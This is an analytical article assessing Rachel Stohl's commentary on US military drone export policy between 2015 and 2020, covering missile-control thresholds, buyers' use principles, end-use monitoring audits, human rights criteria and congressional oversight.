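# Rachel Stohl's analysis of US armed drone export policy, 2015 to 2020

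## Export rules for military drones and Stohl's work on them

Rachel Stohl is an arms-trade analyst at the Stimson Center, a nonpartisan policy research centre in Washington. Between 2015 and 2020, the US government adopted three policies on the export of military drones, one under President Barack Obama and two under President Donald Trump, and Stohl commented on all three. A drone, officially called an unmanned aerial system (UAS), is an aircraft with no crew on board, together with its control equipment. Most US military drones carry no weapons, according to the Stimson Center's *Recommendations and Report of the Task Force on US Drone Policy* (2014), but the dispute over exports has largely been about armed drones.

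Large military drones fall under both the general rules for US arms sales and an international arrangement to limit the spread of missiles. The arrangement also covers uncrewed aircraft because some of them could be used for the same purpose as missiles.

### Two routes to a foreign buyer

The State Department controls exports of military drones under the Arms Export Control Act, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The law requires officials to consider whether a sale would contribute to an arms race or regional instability. It also limits how buyers may use US weapons and forbids them from transferring the weapons to anyone else without US permission. The Commerce Department regulates exports of commercial drones separately.

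A foreign government can buy a US military drone in two ways. In Foreign Military Sales (FMS), the US government acts as the seller, signing the agreement with the buyer and obtaining the aircraft from the manufacturer. In Direct Commercial Sales (DCS), the manufacturer negotiates with the buyer and then needs an export licence. Officials can therefore stop a sale on either route, but the routes differ in who negotiates with the buyer and how early the government can influence the terms.

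Direct commercial sales (DCS) still require US government permission after the contract is negotiated. An April 2018 Stimson Center analysis accurately described DCS as letting industry negotiate contracts without US government involvement, but it did not mention this later step. The law firm Baker McKenzie told its clients that that month's policy changes did not directly affect the licensing requirements for drones.

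On both routes, officials assess the sale under the Conventional Arms Transfer (CAT) policy, the presidential policy that lists what they must consider before approving any US arms export. Obama issued a version in January 2014, and Trump replaced it in April 2018 with one that put more emphasis on the US economy. The drone policies add conditions to this general policy. Under the 2015 rules, for example, a proposed sale might also have to pass a Defense Department review of whether the technology was safe to release. The buyer had to accept four principles for proper use and could face checks after delivery.

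### The missile-control thresholds

The second body of rules is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement that the United States and six other countries founded in 1987 and that now has 35 members. It is meant to limit the spread of missiles and other uncrewed systems that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The members agree on common guidelines and a list of controlled items, and each applies them through its own laws. No central body issues licences, so in practice the US government decides how the guidelines apply to American drones.

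The list has two categories. Category I covers complete systems able to carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems and the factories that make them. Governments should normally refuse to export such systems, a rule called the "strong presumption of denial", though they may approve a sale on rare occasions. Category II covers less sensitive items, which governments have more freedom to approve. It includes complete drones with a range of at least 300 km, even if they carry less than 500 kg.

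The MQ-9 Reaper, the best-known American armed drone, is a Category I system because it exceeds both the range and payload thresholds. The US Air Force lists its range as about 1,850 km, roughly six times the threshold, and its payload as about 1,700 kg, more than three times the threshold. The Reaper would still be in Category I without its missiles, since the guidelines also cover unarmed drones, and one that can lift half a tonne of cameras can lift the same weight of weapons.

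The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 is a much smaller armed drone. It can stay in the air for about a day, long enough to fly well past 300 km, but its manufacturer, Baykar, gives its payload as 150 kg. A system must meet both the range and payload thresholds to fall in Category I. The TB2 meets only the range threshold, so it belongs in Category II, and an American company that built the same aircraft could seek permission to export it without having to overcome the presumption of denial.

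The comparison matters because the MTCR is not a regime for armed drones, though people often speak as if it were. In 2015 the law firm Kelley Drye wrote, in *New U.S. Policy on Armed Drone Exports Steals the Spotlight*, that armed systems usually qualify as Category I, which is a reasonable description of the Reaper but not of armed drones as a class. Category I is also not a ban. The United States has exported Category I drones to France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, according to the Congressional Research Service, and all four are members of the regime.

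### Three policies, two of them classified

On 17 February 2015 the Obama administration announced a drone export policy that set conditions on buyers and kept the presumption of denial for Category I systems. On 19 April 2018 the Trump administration replaced it with a policy meant to help US manufacturers compete, chiefly by allowing direct commercial sales (DCS) of drones that had previously been sold through the government. On 24 July 2020 the administration decided to treat selected Category I drones, none able to fly faster than 800 km/h, as Category II.

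The government classified both the 2015 and the 2018 policy. In 2015 it released a fact sheet of a few pages, the State Department's *U.S. Export Policy for Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015). In 2018 it released another fact sheet, and two officials took part in an on-the-record conference call: Peter Navarro, Trump's assistant for trade and manufacturing, and Tina Kaidanow, a senior State Department official for political-military affairs. The State Department's *Briefing on Updated Conventional Arms Transfer Policy and Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (2018) records the call. By contrast, the White House published both the 2014 and the 2018 versions of the CAT policy.

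Stohl therefore worked from much the same few pages as everyone else outside government, including the lawyers who advise exporters. Arnold & Porter (2015), another law firm, noted that the Obama policy itself was classified, so it summarised the fact sheet instead.

The 2015 fact sheet lists "potential requirements", including that sales of "sensitive systems" go through FMS. It does not define a sensitive system or explain when the requirement would apply. A few weeks later, Stohl wrote in *The Age of Drones* that the policy could require all sales to go through FMS, which is broader than the fact sheet's wording. An op-ed she wrote with a colleague at about the same time refers only to "sensitive systems".

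Kaidanow told reporters in April 2018 that strike-enabling technology would no longer have to go through FMS, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Policies Promote Arms, Drone Exports*. Strike-enabling technology is equipment that lets a drone release weapons or guide those of another platform. Kaidanow's example was a laser target designator, which marks a target but is not itself a weapon. The remark implies that under the Obama policy even an unarmed drone with such a designator had needed a government-to-government sale. Kaidanow said that direct sales meant "fewer barriers and less confusion" and could speed up delivery.

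Accounts of the change still differed slightly. In the Stimson Center's *An Action Plan on U.S. Drone Policy* (2018), Stohl's team wrote that industry could now sell armed drones directly, and treated the end of special scrutiny for laser designators as a separate change. The two accounts are compatible, but it is impossible to tell exactly what the new rules allowed without the classified text.

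The most important gap concerns large drones. The government did not release the 2015 policy's standards for deciding when a Category I export could go ahead. An outsider could check whether Stohl had described the published conditions correctly, but could judge how strictly officials applied them only from the sales they approved or refused and from their later public statements. The 2020 change was easier to examine because the government announced the speed limit, and the Commerce Department published a rule in January 2021 that made the corresponding changes for dual-use drones (those with both civilian and military uses).

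### Stohl's part in the work

Stohl worked on the wider arms trade before she turned to drones. She was an analyst at the Center for Defense Information in Washington from 1998 to 2009, according to a Stimson Center biography. From 2010 to 2013 she was the consultant to the United Nations process on the Arms Trade Treaty, according to a profile by the Swedish research institute SIPRI. By February 2016 she was directing Stimson's programme on conventional defence. In April 2026 she was Stimson's Senior Vice President of Research Programs.

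Her name is attached to several kinds of publication, and they do not all carry the same authority as statements of her own views.

The earliest is the report of the Stimson Task Force on U.S. Drone Policy, published in June 2014. John Abizaid, a retired general who had led US Central Command, and Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon adviser, chaired the task force. Its ten members included former officials of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Departments of Defense, State and Commerce. Stohl directed the project but was not a member, so the conclusions are those of the members, who took part as individuals. The group spent a year mainly on the American use of lethal drones, especially to kill terrorism suspects away from recognised battlefields. Of the eight recommendations in the Stimson Center's *High-Level National Security Experts Release Comprehensive Recommendations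 On Obama Administration’s Drone Policy* (2014), only one dealt with export controls, and it also covered the rules for civil aviation.

Stohl was the main author of the February 2016 report card *Grading Progress on U.S. Drone Policy*, which graded the Obama administration from A to F on each of the task force's recommendations. Export policy received a C, the highest grade given. The report card was Stimson's own analysis. Task force members contributed to it, but the group as a whole did not endorse it (Stimson Center, *Obama Administration Receives Poor Grades On Reforming U.S. Drone Policy*, 2016).

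She explained the grade under her own name in the online journal Lawfare. In *Grading the Obama Administration's Progress on Drone Policy*, Stohl (2016) wrote that the administration had added obligations for buyers, but that there was little information on how the process worked in practice, and officials had still not identified the factors that would let an exporter overcome the presumption of denial. She acknowledged that the grades rested only on public information and that the government might have taken further steps in secret. Three of the twelve grades were a U, for "unknown". The report card is therefore limited, because a poor grade could reflect either inaction or a lack of disclosure.

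The Action Plan of June 2018 followed the second policy by about two months. Stohl again directed the project, and her research associate, Shannon Dick, did much of the research and drafting with her. Stimson took responsibility for the text. A study group of eleven outside experts, including lawyers in private practice, former officials and staff of human rights organisations, advised them. The Open Society Foundations, a grant-making network, supported the project and had an adviser in the study group. For this plan, Stohl had at least one source beyond the published record, a meeting in October 2017 with staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and defence staff. The meeting, which Stimson described as background, took place six months before the new export policy appeared. The plan largely excluded the future development and use of autonomous systems that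 operate without human control.

Stohl's own views are easiest to identify in her shorter pieces. She is the sole author of the Lawfare article, *The Age of Drones*, and a USA Today op-ed. The op-ed, *Obama's failing record on drones* (Stohl, 2016), pressed the president to settle on a sustainable drone policy before leaving office. The Stimson Center's list of its drone work also includes a 2016 Defense News op-ed whose title concerns drone export rules, but the list does not name the author.

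The fullest early analysis of the Obama export policy is *What Obama's Drone Export Policy Really Means*, which Stohl and Peter Lichtenbaum wrote for Breaking Defense, a defence news site, soon after the February 2015 announcement. Lichtenbaum was a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling and a former senior Commerce Department official in charge of export administration. He had sat on the 2014 task force and later joined the 2018 study group. The two argued that press reports were wrong to say the policy had opened the floodgates, and that it had increased scrutiny. They noted that Britain had been able to buy armed Reapers before the policy existed.

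They wanted officials to explain what would justify selling a Category I drone, but they did not argue for stopping exports. Part of their complaint was that manufacturers could not plan their investments because the government did not disclose its criteria. They also suggested that Washington look into selling "UAS services", so that a foreign government could use a drone without owning or controlling it.

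## Buyers' promises and checks after delivery

In Breaking Defense, Stohl and Lichtenbaum argued that the press had misread the 2015 policy and that it tightened control, citing its new conditions for military drone sales. The government might now insist on Foreign Military Sales (FMS) for sensitive systems and might also demand enhanced end-use monitoring, a stricter form of the checks that US officials make after delivery. Perhaps most important, in their view, every buyer had to accept four principles for proper use before a sale could go ahead.

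Under the State Department fact sheet, a buyer of US military drones undertakes:

- to follow international law when using them, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law where these apply;
- to use armed and other advanced drones for force only where international law gives a lawful basis, such as self-defence;
- not to carry out unlawful surveillance of its own population, or use unlawful force against it;
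- to train operators, as appropriate, so as to reduce the risk of unintended injury or damage.

Much of what buyers promise repeats duties that states already have. The new element was that they had to make the promise to the US government in writing. This was also the firmest part of the policy, since the fact sheet commits the government to requiring the principles but lists monitoring and the use of Foreign Military Sales (FMS) under "potential requirements".

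The thesis later gained unexpected support from Trump administration officials. In the April 2018 press call recorded in the State Department's *Briefing on Updated Conventional Arms Transfer Policy* (2018), Navarro complained of "overly restrictive policies" under Obama. He was arguing for a change, so he had reason to exaggerate. Kaidanow said more specifically that officials had judged a drone with strike-enabling technology by the same criteria as an armed drone. It is hard to establish how much stricter this was than the practice before 2015, because the government never published a full account of either.

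### From principle to contract term

The agreement in an FMS sale is called a Letter of Offer and Acceptance. Four months after the policy appeared, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon agency that manages these sales, added a standard note on drones to its manual. Its memo 15-21, *Note on Principles of Use of Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), required officials to include the note in every letter that covered a military drone, armed or unarmed.

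In the note, the buyer first promises not to fit strike-enabling technology to an American drone, or American strike-enabling technology to a foreign drone, without US consent. The note then repeats the four principles with little change. The memo's definition of strike-enabling technology covers bomb racks, missile rails and the laser designators that mark targets for bombs, whatever the size of the aircraft. It excludes cameras, infrared sensors, some radars and the laser range-finders that measure the distance to a target.

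These details strengthen the 2015 thesis because they show that the conditions applied to much more than large armed drones. A government that bought only bomb racks for a small drone had to sign the same promises as one that bought a Reaper. When the United States paid for the equipment under programmes to build up partner forces, the recipient had to agree in writing before the transfer. A later version of that note also requires the Defense Security Cooperation Agency to consent in writing before anything ships.

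A promise written into the contract can have legal consequences. The Arms Export Control Act bars further sales to a government that has used US weapons in substantial violation of the agreed terms, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The wording of those terms matters. In one case GAO describes, officials had reported that a foreign partner might be using an American aircraft for unauthorised purposes, but the State Department found no violation because the letter of offer had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use.

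### Stohl's reasons for doubt

Stohl never treated buyers' promises as a guarantee. She and Lichtenbaum wrote in 2015 that the principles would be difficult to enforce. She explained her reasoning most fully in a 2020 article for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, shortly before the third policy change.

Stohl wrote that once a drone leaves American hands, Washington loses its ability to influence how and where the buyer uses it. It can ask for promises but has "limited means to enforce them". That is broadly right for a finished sale, though a little too absolute. Under the contract note, the buyer still needs US permission to modify the aircraft, and the 2020 policy added or kept a duty to consult, but neither lets Washington stop a particular strike.

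The remaining sanction is to refuse the next sale, which Stohl called an "empty threat" that many governments see through. US law gives her view some support, because a president can keep cash sales going despite a violation by certifying that ending them would significantly harm US security, unless Congress passes a joint resolution finding a substantial violation. US practice supports her view more strongly. GAO selected twelve possible violations by twelve foreign partners to illustrate different kinds of case, and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those partners while the cases were under investigation. The twelve are not a representative sample, and an open investigation is not a proven breach. In another case, after confirming an unauthorised transfer, the State Department paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions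 of dollars. The threat is therefore weak but not empty, at least where the partner depends on American aid.

Stohl's last reason concerns American conduct. In 2015 she and Lichtenbaum wrote that the principles "may even represent a stricter standard" than the United States applied to its own drone programme. In a press comment republished by the Stimson Center, she made the same claim without the qualifier "may". By 2020 she was writing that the United States had lost the moral authority to tell others "do as I say, not as I do" because of a decade of strikes abroad with little transparency or accountability.

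Read literally, the principles hold buyers to no stricter standard than the United States accepts, since they forbid only what is unlawful. But outsiders could not check whether American strikes met that standard. When Stohl graded the administration in February 2016, it had still not released the legal framework for its lethal strikes, and she gave it an F for oversight and accountability. A buyer could likewise promise to act lawfully while keeping its legal reasoning secret. This part of her argument concerns Washington's ability to persuade others and does not show that any particular buyer broke a promise.

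The C for export controls in the same report card partly reflects these doubts. Stohl complained that the public knew little about how the buyers' new obligations worked, and she faulted officials for not separating military from commercial drones. She still called the grade a bright spot, "if one can call a C a bright spot". Her complaint about secrecy was slightly too broad, because Memo 15-21 had been in force for eight months and the agency had put its text in the online manual, where anyone could read what buyers had to sign. But nobody outside government could see which buyers had signed or what officials did when a buyer broke its promises.

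### The 2016 declaration

Stohl and Lichtenbaum also worried in 2015 that rival exporters might undercut the American conditions. The administration responded with a Joint Declaration on the export and use of armed or strike-enabled drones, which the State Department published with 44 countries on 5 October 2016. By late October, 48 had joined (Jensen, 2016, *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*). China and Israel, both major suppliers, stayed out, as did France and the United Arab Emirates, both important buyers.

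Lawfare listed five principles. International law applies to the use of armed drones. Exports should follow existing arms control and non-proliferation arrangements. Exporters should weigh the buyer's record of keeping its international commitments. They should also report their transfers openly. The signatories should go on to discuss more detailed standards.

Stohl called the effort "both desirable and needed" but thought its standards were too low. In an email to Foreign Policy magazine, which the Stimson Center reproduces in *Rachel Stohl quoted in Foreign Policy on the recent announcement*, she wrote that they were lower than those the United States applied to its own exports. She argued that a government could sign, "tick a box" and claim to be acting responsibly, so the declaration "could be seen as a blank check for future exports and use". A week before publication, she had attributed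 the same fear to unnamed critics, according to the Stimson Center website's summary of her Defense News op-ed, but by October she was expressing it as her own.

Stohl was right about the standards. Under the American rules, each buyer had to sign specific promises before delivery. The five principles don't require an exporter to obtain such promises, and Jensen quotes the declaration as calling for reports on military exports only "where appropriate".

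Her commercial argument is weaker. She told Defense News that the declaration could harm US industry by holding it to higher standards than its competitors, according to Stimson Center's *Rachel Stohl quoted in Defense News on U.S. declaration on drone use*. But American firms already faced stricter rules than their rivals before the declaration. It could worsen their disadvantage only by making the lower standard look respectable, and the two best-known rival suppliers had not signed it. In another comment on the Stimson Center website, she said more carefully that the declaration "could continue" to leave foreign companies with an edge.

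By 2017, 53 states had endorsed the original principles, and a US-led group was drafting more detailed standards. Some civil society organisations, which had no stake in American sales, also objected to the "weakness and vagueness" of the original principles, according to Article 36's *Joint civil society statement on US-led drone export initiative*.

### The three changes of 2018

The Trump administration dealt with the gap between American and foreign rules by easing its own. In an analysis published on the Stimson Center website on 30 April 2018, Stohl named three notable changes in the new drone policy: permission for direct commercial sales (DCS), an end to the special scrutiny of laser designators, and a change in enhanced end-use monitoring from "obligatory" to "possible". She had made the same claim about monitoring three days earlier in an Axios article, *With eye on exports boost,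 Trump admin revises arms transfer policies* (Stohl, 2018).

Officials confirmed and explained the first two changes on the press call. Navarro gave commercial and strategic reasons. He called the Chinese Wing Loong II a "clear knockoff" of the Reaper, blamed Obama's restrictions for letting China into the market, and promised that direct sales would "level the playing field". He forecast a market of more than $50 billion a year within a decade, though the Teal Group, a market research firm, had projected in 2015 that the whole drone market, civilian and military, would reach only $14 billion in 2025, according to Jensen. Kaidanow gave an administrative reason for dropping the scrutiny of laser designators, saying that treating strike-enabled drones as essentially unarmed would reduce confusion.

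Stohl's claim that the 2018 policy turned enhanced end-use monitoring from an obligation into a possibility fits the published record less well. The 2015 fact sheet lists "end-use monitoring", without the word "enhanced", among potential requirements, and Stohl's own article of that year describes enhanced monitoring as a potential requirement. If it was only potential in 2015, the 2018 policy could not have made that change. The classified text may have been stricter than the fact sheet, and Stohl may have known something of it from her contacts with officials, but she cites only the public fact sheet. Navarro added to the confusion by telling reporters that "stringent end-use monitoring" would continue and that the new policies "require enhanced end-use monitoring".

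The next version of the policy is closer to Stohl's description than to Navarro's. Under the State Department's July 2020 text, reproduced in Airscope's *U.S. Policy on the Export of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, any military drone sale "may" be subject to end-use monitoring, and a sale through FMS may also be subject to enhanced monitoring. So "possible" was accurate for 2020 at least, but on the public evidence "obligatory" was the wrong word for the earlier policy.

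Under the same text, enhanced monitoring is only an option for Foreign Military Sales (FMS), so it does not cover armed drones that companies sell directly, whatever officials think of the buyer. Permission to sell directly may therefore have loosened the checks on armed drones more than any change in the wording on monitoring. Stohl noted both changes but did not draw out this link. The State Department checks commercial sales before licensing, before shipment and after delivery under a separate programme called Blue Lantern. Fewer than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

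The 2020 policy kept some special conditions and checks for drones, so Stohl also went too far in concluding that they would be treated like most other weapons and would "no longer require special export conditions or end-use checks". The policy keeps its four principles and applies them to direct commercial sales as well as to FMS. Governments that buy armed or Category I drones must also consult Washington periodically on how they use them. Unlike most of the other checks, these consultations address use, but they rely on the buyer's own account.

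Two further memos show what happened to the contracts. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Revised Notes on Principles of Use of Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), or memo 20-31, put the 2018 policy into effect more than two years late. It removed every reference to strike-enabling technology and kept the principles. The removal had uneven results:

- A government that buys only bomb racks or a laser designator through FMS no longer has to sign the note.
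- The promise to use force only on a lawful basis now covers "armed" drones alone. An unarmed drone that guides another aircraft's bomb falls outside it, though the general promise to obey international law still applies.
- The ban on modifying an American drone without permission became broader, at least on paper, because it now covers any technology and not just equipment for strikes.

Memo 20-31 thus confirms Stohl's point about laser designators, and it contradicts her view that special conditions would disappear.

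The other memo, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Mandatory Enhanced End-Use Monitoring (EEUM) physical security and accountability note* (2022), is numbered 21-90 and dated 19 January 2022, a year into the Biden administration. It requires every FMS contract for a drone or component that the Pentagon has designated for enhanced monitoring to include a detailed security note. Enhanced monitoring therefore applies only to items on the Pentagon's list, and for those it is compulsory. The memo doesn't establish what the rule was in 2015, but it does show that the loosening Stohl described in 2018 did not last for the listed systems.

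Nearly all of the note covers the drone's physical security. US officials certify the site before delivery. The buyer must put up a seven-foot fence, park the aircraft at least 250 feet from the edge of the base, and keep loose components in a steel cage with two locks. No one person may hold both keys. An armed team must be able to arrive within ten minutes. The buyer counts every listed item by serial number each quarter and reports any loss or theft to the US embassy within 24 hours. The note mentions "end-use requirements" in general terms, but it has no procedure for finding out whom the buyer has used the drone to watch or attack.

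### What the audits found

US auditors have repeatedly examined whether such checks work. Their reports cover all kinds of weapons and equipment, mostly in government-to-government transfers, and none is specifically about drones. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (September 2026) listed oversight of US security assistance as one of two areas at the State Department that needed prompt attention.

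Enhanced monitoring is meant to keep track of weapons, but even this can break down in wartime. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general published its *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025). As of November 2024, the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the items in Israel subject to enhanced monitoring, down from 69% before the war in Gaza, according to Defense News (2025). The investigators blamed staff shortages and conditions in Israel, and warned that sensitive weapons could fall into hostile hands.

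GAO's audit of September 2025 dealt more directly with misuse. As of February 2025, the Pentagon's tracker listed 158 possible violations. Many were found through the monitoring itself, for example when an inspector counting night-vision goggles found some missing. Twelve came from news reports or social media and fifteen from the foreign partners. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. One concerned poor security and two concerned vehicles that ended up with a hostile armed group, so none was about a partner's own use of a weapon. Of the 53 investigations still open, 23 had been with the State Department for more than three years. The department agreed with all six of the audit's recommendations, but GAO still listed them all as open in April 2026.

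In 2023, the State Department set up a separate process for reports that foreign forces had harmed civilians with American weapons. GAO found in *Human Rights* (April 2025) that the process did not fully address the risk of abuse. It recommended a way to take in allegations from outside groups, but the department replied that this would be impractical, according to GAO's summary. The process had not led to action, or even a plan for action, in any case that officials judged credible, according to Just Security's *State’s Program for Responding to Civilian Harm Caused by American Weapons*.

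GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), an audit of equipment in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, reported that Guatemalan authorities had allegedly misused American Jeeps several times. The Pentagon concluded that in one case they had sent the vehicles to intimidate US embassy staff. Golden Sentry, the Pentagon's monitoring programme, checks whether recipients still have equipment and keep it secure. Pentagon officials told the auditors that it is not designed to verify how recipients use the equipment, and that they relied mainly on third-party reports to identify misuse. GAO recommended evaluating whether the programme gives reasonable assurance about use, and still listed that recommendation as open in June 2026.

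This supports Stohl's view that Washington has few means to enforce the principles, but it weakens her 2018 account of enhanced monitoring. She described it as a check that weapons are in the right place, in the right hands and "used in accordance with the terms of transfer". The law calls for a programme that covers use as far as practicable, but in practice the checks deal mainly with where the weapons are and who holds them. Making the checks obligatory for every drone would therefore help Washington to find a stolen aircraft but would seldom reveal an unlawful strike.

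## The buyer's human rights record

Because checks after delivery reveal so little about use, much depends on what officials ask about a buyer before they approve a sale. They can ask what the buyer has done, such as whether its forces have bombed civilians or passed weapons on to others, and what it is likely to do with the particular weapon on order. Past conduct is usually the best evidence of future conduct, and it is harder to argue away than a prediction, which a buyer can answer by promising to behave better. But the two questions can have different answers. A government with a bad record may want a patrol aircraft that it could hardly misuse, and a new government with no record may want an armed one.

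### The 2014 and 2018 criteria

In April 2018 Stohl argued that the new Conventional Arms Transfer (CAT) policy no longer considered the buyer's record, only future risk. In Axios, she called this the policy's greatest shift and said that a country's human rights or democratic record was "no longer determinative". She wrote that past transgressions were "forgiven" as long as the sale promoted US economic interests. In a longer analysis on the Stimson Center website, she added that leaving out past behaviour "seemingly disregards statutory requirements".

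The two texts support Stohl's analysis on human rights. The White House's *United States Conventional Arms Transfer Policy* (2014) gives officials thirteen criteria. One is the buyer's record on human rights, democratisation, counterterrorism and proliferation, and another is the likelihood that the buyer would use the arms to commit abuses. Trump's replacement of April 2018, the White House's *United States Conventional Arms Transfer Policy*, keeps a risk test, but its criterion on the buyer's record covers only proliferation.

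| Subject | 2014 policy | 2018 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's human rights, democracy and counterterrorism record | A criterion | Absent |
| Buyer's proliferation record | A criterion | A criterion |
| Risk of misuse | Human rights abuses and "serious" violations of the law of armed conflict | Human rights abuses and any violation of the law of armed conflict, as well as terrorism, mass atrocities and organised crime |
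| Actual knowledge that the buyer will use the arms for atrocities | Bars the sale | Bars the sale |
| Helping partners reduce civilian harm | Absent | A policy aim |

Stohl's general statement about past behaviour is too broad, because the line on proliferation survives. The drafters kept the idea of a record for proliferation but removed it for human rights, which suggests that the omission was deliberate. A second change also suggests this. In 2014 the government undertook to consider restraint, case by case, in its own sales to "states whose behavior is a cause for serious concern". The 2018 text uses almost the same phrase only in a passage on multilateral arrangements.

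"Determinative" was the wrong word, though. The 2014 criteria were not weighted, so a bad record had never settled a decision by itself. "Forgiven" is also too strong, because the 2018 policy does not stop officials from considering a buyer's past conduct when they assess risk.

The Arms Control Association read the same document more favourably in May 2018. It found that many of the human rights provisions remained, but were gathered into one section instead of repeated throughout, as they had been in the Obama policy. The risk test became wider in some respects, as the table shows, but no longer included the concern that a sale might "identify the United States" with a buyer's abuses.

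Stohl accepted that the criteria were "largely consistent" with those of 2014, and she credited the new policy with being the first US arms transfer policy to mention civilian harm. But the mention appears among the policy's aims, not among the considerations that officials must weigh. The stated aim is also to reduce harm partly "through United States sales", so an official could cite it as a reason to sell a more precise weapon.

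Stohl did not name the statute she had in mind, but the closest fit is section 502B of the Foreign Assistance Act. With specified exceptions, the section bars security assistance, including arms sales, to a government that engages in a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations. Officials must look at a government's conduct to apply that test. A presidential memorandum cannot repeal a law, and under the 2018 policy officials must still meet the requirements of the Foreign Assistance Act. Kaidanow, the State Department official who presented the policy to reporters, also said that it left the legal requirements unchanged.

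The law therefore still applied under the 2018 policy. But the policy dropped the 2014 requirement that officials consider a buyer's poor human rights record even if it fell short of a consistent pattern of gross violations.

It is uncertain whether this changed any sale. According to the Stimson Center's *Policy Void*, GAO found in 2019 that the process for arms transfers had not changed when Trump's policy replaced Obama's. Officials can reach different decisions through the same process, so the finding does not refute Stohl, but she gave no example of a sale that depended on the missing criterion. She wrote at the time that much of the document was "simply rhetoric" and that its practical effect was unclear.

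### The policy in force in late 2026

President Joe Biden restored the buyer's record as a consideration. The White House's *Memorandum on United States Conventional Arms Transfer Policy* (2023) barred any transfer that was "more likely than not" to contribute to atrocities or other serious violations. To assess that risk, officials had to consider the buyer's "current and past actions" and credible reports of earlier violations. The memorandum thus used the record as evidence of the risk, which is more natural than listing the two separately, as the 2014 policy did.

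The Biden policy's stricter wording did not guarantee that decisions would be stricter too. Writing for the Stimson Center in 2026, Stohl and her colleague Elias Yousif judged that the policy's promise "remained unfulfilled" and pointed to largely unconditional military support for Israel's campaign in Gaza.

Trump rescinded the Biden policy in March 2025, leaving the United States without a CAT policy for the first time since 1977. In April an executive order, *Reforming Foreign Defense Sales to Improve Speed and Accountability*, directed the State and Defense Departments to implement the 2018 policy "or any successor policy directive". A February 2026 order supplements rather than replaces the 2018 policy, according to the Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities*. The new order puts the needs of American industry first. Abramson and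 Klare (2026) pointed out in *New Trump Strategy Promotes U.S. Arms Industry* that it does not mention human rights.

So the 2018 policy applies again, and the only part of the buyer's record it covers is proliferation. The omission of human rights matters more for drones now than when Stohl first criticized it. Since September 2025, the State Department has reviewed drone exports case by case under the CAT policy, much as it reviews fighter aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service. Large drones used to face a presumption of denial whatever the buyer's conduct, so limits on their export now depend more on the CAT criteria.

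### What the Action Plan proposed

The June 2018 Action Plan from the Stimson Center recommended a fuller procedure for drone exports. Before the transfer, the buyer would give written assurances about how it would use the aircraft. Officials would examine the buyer's record on human rights and the law of armed conflict, and judge whether it had the "will and capacity" to obey international law after the sale. After delivery, officials would monitor the drones and begin corrective action if they found violations.

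The four principles already served as written assurances, and the plan called for their "continuation". Its main addition to the 2018 policy was the assessment of the buyer. It is useful to assess a buyer's capacity as well as its will, because a government may want to spare civilians and still kill them through bad intelligence. The plan made a similar point about American strikes, where a drone's precision does not help if the intelligence about the target is wrong. It recommended that US officials teach buyers about common errors in intelligence and communications, and encourage them to adopt their own policies for limiting civilian casualties.

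The recommendation does not settle the hardest decisions, which are how bad a buyer's record must be to rule out a sale and what corrective action would involve. It also depends on monitoring that, in practice, mostly establishes where a weapon is.

Under the plan, officials would need procedures for regularly vetting the credibility of a partner's assurances before sharing intelligence from American drones to support that partner's lethal strikes. The plan did not recommend the same vetting of assurances from governments that buy the drones, though the reasons for it are at least as strong.

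### A vote in Congress

All these tests leave the decision with the executive branch, and Congress has only a weak say. The government must notify Congress of certain large sales, whether FMS or DCS. Congress then has 30 days to block the agreement and can still act until delivery, according to the Arms Control Association. To stop a sale, both chambers must pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In 2019 Trump vetoed three such resolutions on sales involving Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him.

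By custom, senior members of the two foreign affairs committees can also place a hold on a sale before the formal notice. The custom does not bind a president. Abramson and Klare reported that the administration disregarded it in January 2026 and formally notified Congress of $6 billion in arms sales to Israel.

Stohl proposed in June 2020 that Congress could require its own approval for every drone export, "rather than forcing a resolution of disapproval to stop a sale". Her article appeared in Common Dreams and, as *Defense industry cheers as the Trump administration is poised to loosen restrictions*, in Responsible Statecraft. Under her proposal, inaction by Congress would stop a sale instead of letting it through, as it does now, and the president could not save the sale with a veto. She wanted legislators to consider how each sale would affect US security, human rights and the laws of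 war. At a minimum, she wrote, Congress should ask for a hearing on the looser missile-control rules that the administration was about to adopt.

Critics would likely object that a compulsory vote on "all drone exports" would cause delays and invite political bargaining, and Stohl did not answer this objection in the article. The requirement would cover even small unarmed aircraft for close allies. A crowded calendar could hold up a harmless sale for months, and members of Congress could demand unrelated concessions for their votes. Buyers can also go elsewhere. David Alexander, president of General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, which makes the Reaper, said the Emiratis "couldn't wait forever" for American decisions and had bought from China and Turkey in the meantime, according to Defense News' *General Atomics, UAE advance talks over MQ-9B drones* (2023). He has a commercial interest, and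 the delay he complained of came from the executive branch, but a compulsory vote would add another step.

Much of the objection would no longer apply if the rule covered only armed or Category I drones and set a deadline for the vote. But the proposal would still need a new law, which a president could veto, so it is least likely to pass under the presidents it is most meant to restrain.

### Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

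The two Gulf states are the obvious hard case because both are rich, have close ties to Washington, and fought in Yemen. Kimball (2020) reports in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* that the United States had refused their earlier requests for drones able to carry large payloads, and that both had struck civilian targets in Yemen. When the administration loosened the missile-control rules in July 2020, Senator Bob Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, said the change had made arms exports to "human rights abusers" more likely.

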